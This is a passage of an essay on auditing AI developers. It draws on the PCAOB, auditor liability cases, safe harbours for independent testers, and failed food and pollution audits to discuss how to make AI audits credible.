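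Other evidence is mixed. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51. But its inspectors still found faults in a third of the audits they checked at BDO and Grant Thornton, and in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits covered by Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors were clearly still looking for faults, though they or the board might have been more lenient with the biggest firms.

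Outsiders can't settle the question because the draft findings are confidential. A supervisor's results are more believable if someone else occasionally repeats its work, as New York State's auditors did with New York City's checks on hiring-software audits.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay more than a government does, but governments would approve its standards. The body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Accreditation would start with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add specialties such as biosecurity. This would test AI skills more directly than the accreditation that management-system certifiers hold now.

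Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove the body's board, which would make the body harder for any one of them to control. The PCAOB has no such protection. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, which survived because the Senate removed that provision. Until an AI equivalent exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for public reviews of audit quality. Reviewers who depended on the AI companies' share of that money would face the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

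### Liability for bad audits and protection for honest ones

An auditor that may have to pay for careless work has a reason to be careful. The client can usually sue for breach of contract, but other readers of the report often can't. In 1931 New York's highest court heard a case brought by Ultramares, a lender that had lost money after relying on an audited balance sheet. The auditors had supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the audited company would show them to lenders. The court still refused to hold them liable to Ultramares for negligence, though it allowed a claim for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

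Courts in other places and times have set different limits on who can sue an auditor, and a French court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP breast implants. But a hospital that relied on a published audit of a language-model developer might have no claim against the auditor. An AI auditing law could give the report's intended readers a right to sue.

Brundage and colleagues warn that unlimited liability might lead small auditors to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, since one lawsuit could cost far more than they will ever earn in fees. Germany caps an auditor's liability unless the auditor deliberately breaks its duties. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing, the country raised the cap for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company from €4 million to €16 million.

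Auditors may also fear that the developer will sue them if an honest report lowers the developer's share price. Independent researchers who test a model without an invitation have even less protection. The developer can close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, or threaten to sue. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use the main computer-crime law to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

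Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", which would protect testers from lawsuits and account closures if they follow published rules, report dangerous flaws responsibly and do not misuse confidential data. Developers could already promise most of this in their own terms of service. The protection has to be narrow, or an auditor could use it to escape responsibility for careless work. A sensible rule would protect an auditor who honestly reports a fault, but not one who declares a model safe without doing the tests.

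### Comfort and what the public expects

Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing is largely a "ritual of verification". As Mökander summarises it, auditors may look for fraud, but their main function is to reassure people. Companies learn to keep the records that auditors like to see, whether or not those records help anyone do the work well. When an audit fails, people tend to demand more audits. Mökander is more hopeful and thinks regular, open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. But he warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which makes accidents more likely if people relax as a result.

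In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon farm in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. Within weeks, listeria on the farm's melons began to make people ill, and 33 of them died. The auditor had noted on the first page of the report that the farm put no disinfectant in the water it used to wash the melons. The checklist didn't require any, so the farm kept its high score, and shops that saw only the rating had no reason to worry.

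The "expectation gap" is accountants' term for the difference between what people think an audit guarantees and what it does. An auditor gives reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, while many people assume that a clean audit means the company is honest and won't go bankrupt. People may similarly take "independently audited" to mean that an AI model is safe, when the auditor only checked whether the developer followed its own policy.

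Part of the gap comes from expectations that no auditor could meet, such as a promise that a model will never cause harm. Clearer reports can reduce these expectations. Another part comes from reasonable demands that the standards leave out, such as clean washing water, and meeting them requires changing the standards. The rest comes from auditors who don't do what the standards already require.

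The Gujarat experiment is the best reply to Power on this last point, because it shows that producing comfort is not an unavoidable part of an auditor's job. The old audits were close to pure ritual. Auditors often made up the figures they filed, and the regulator, which knew the figures were unreliable, hardly read them. Under new terms, some of the same audit firms produced much more accurate reports, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. But random assignment and surprise checks would have done little for the people who ate Jensen's melons, because the auditor had reported the washing water accurately and the checklist did not score it.
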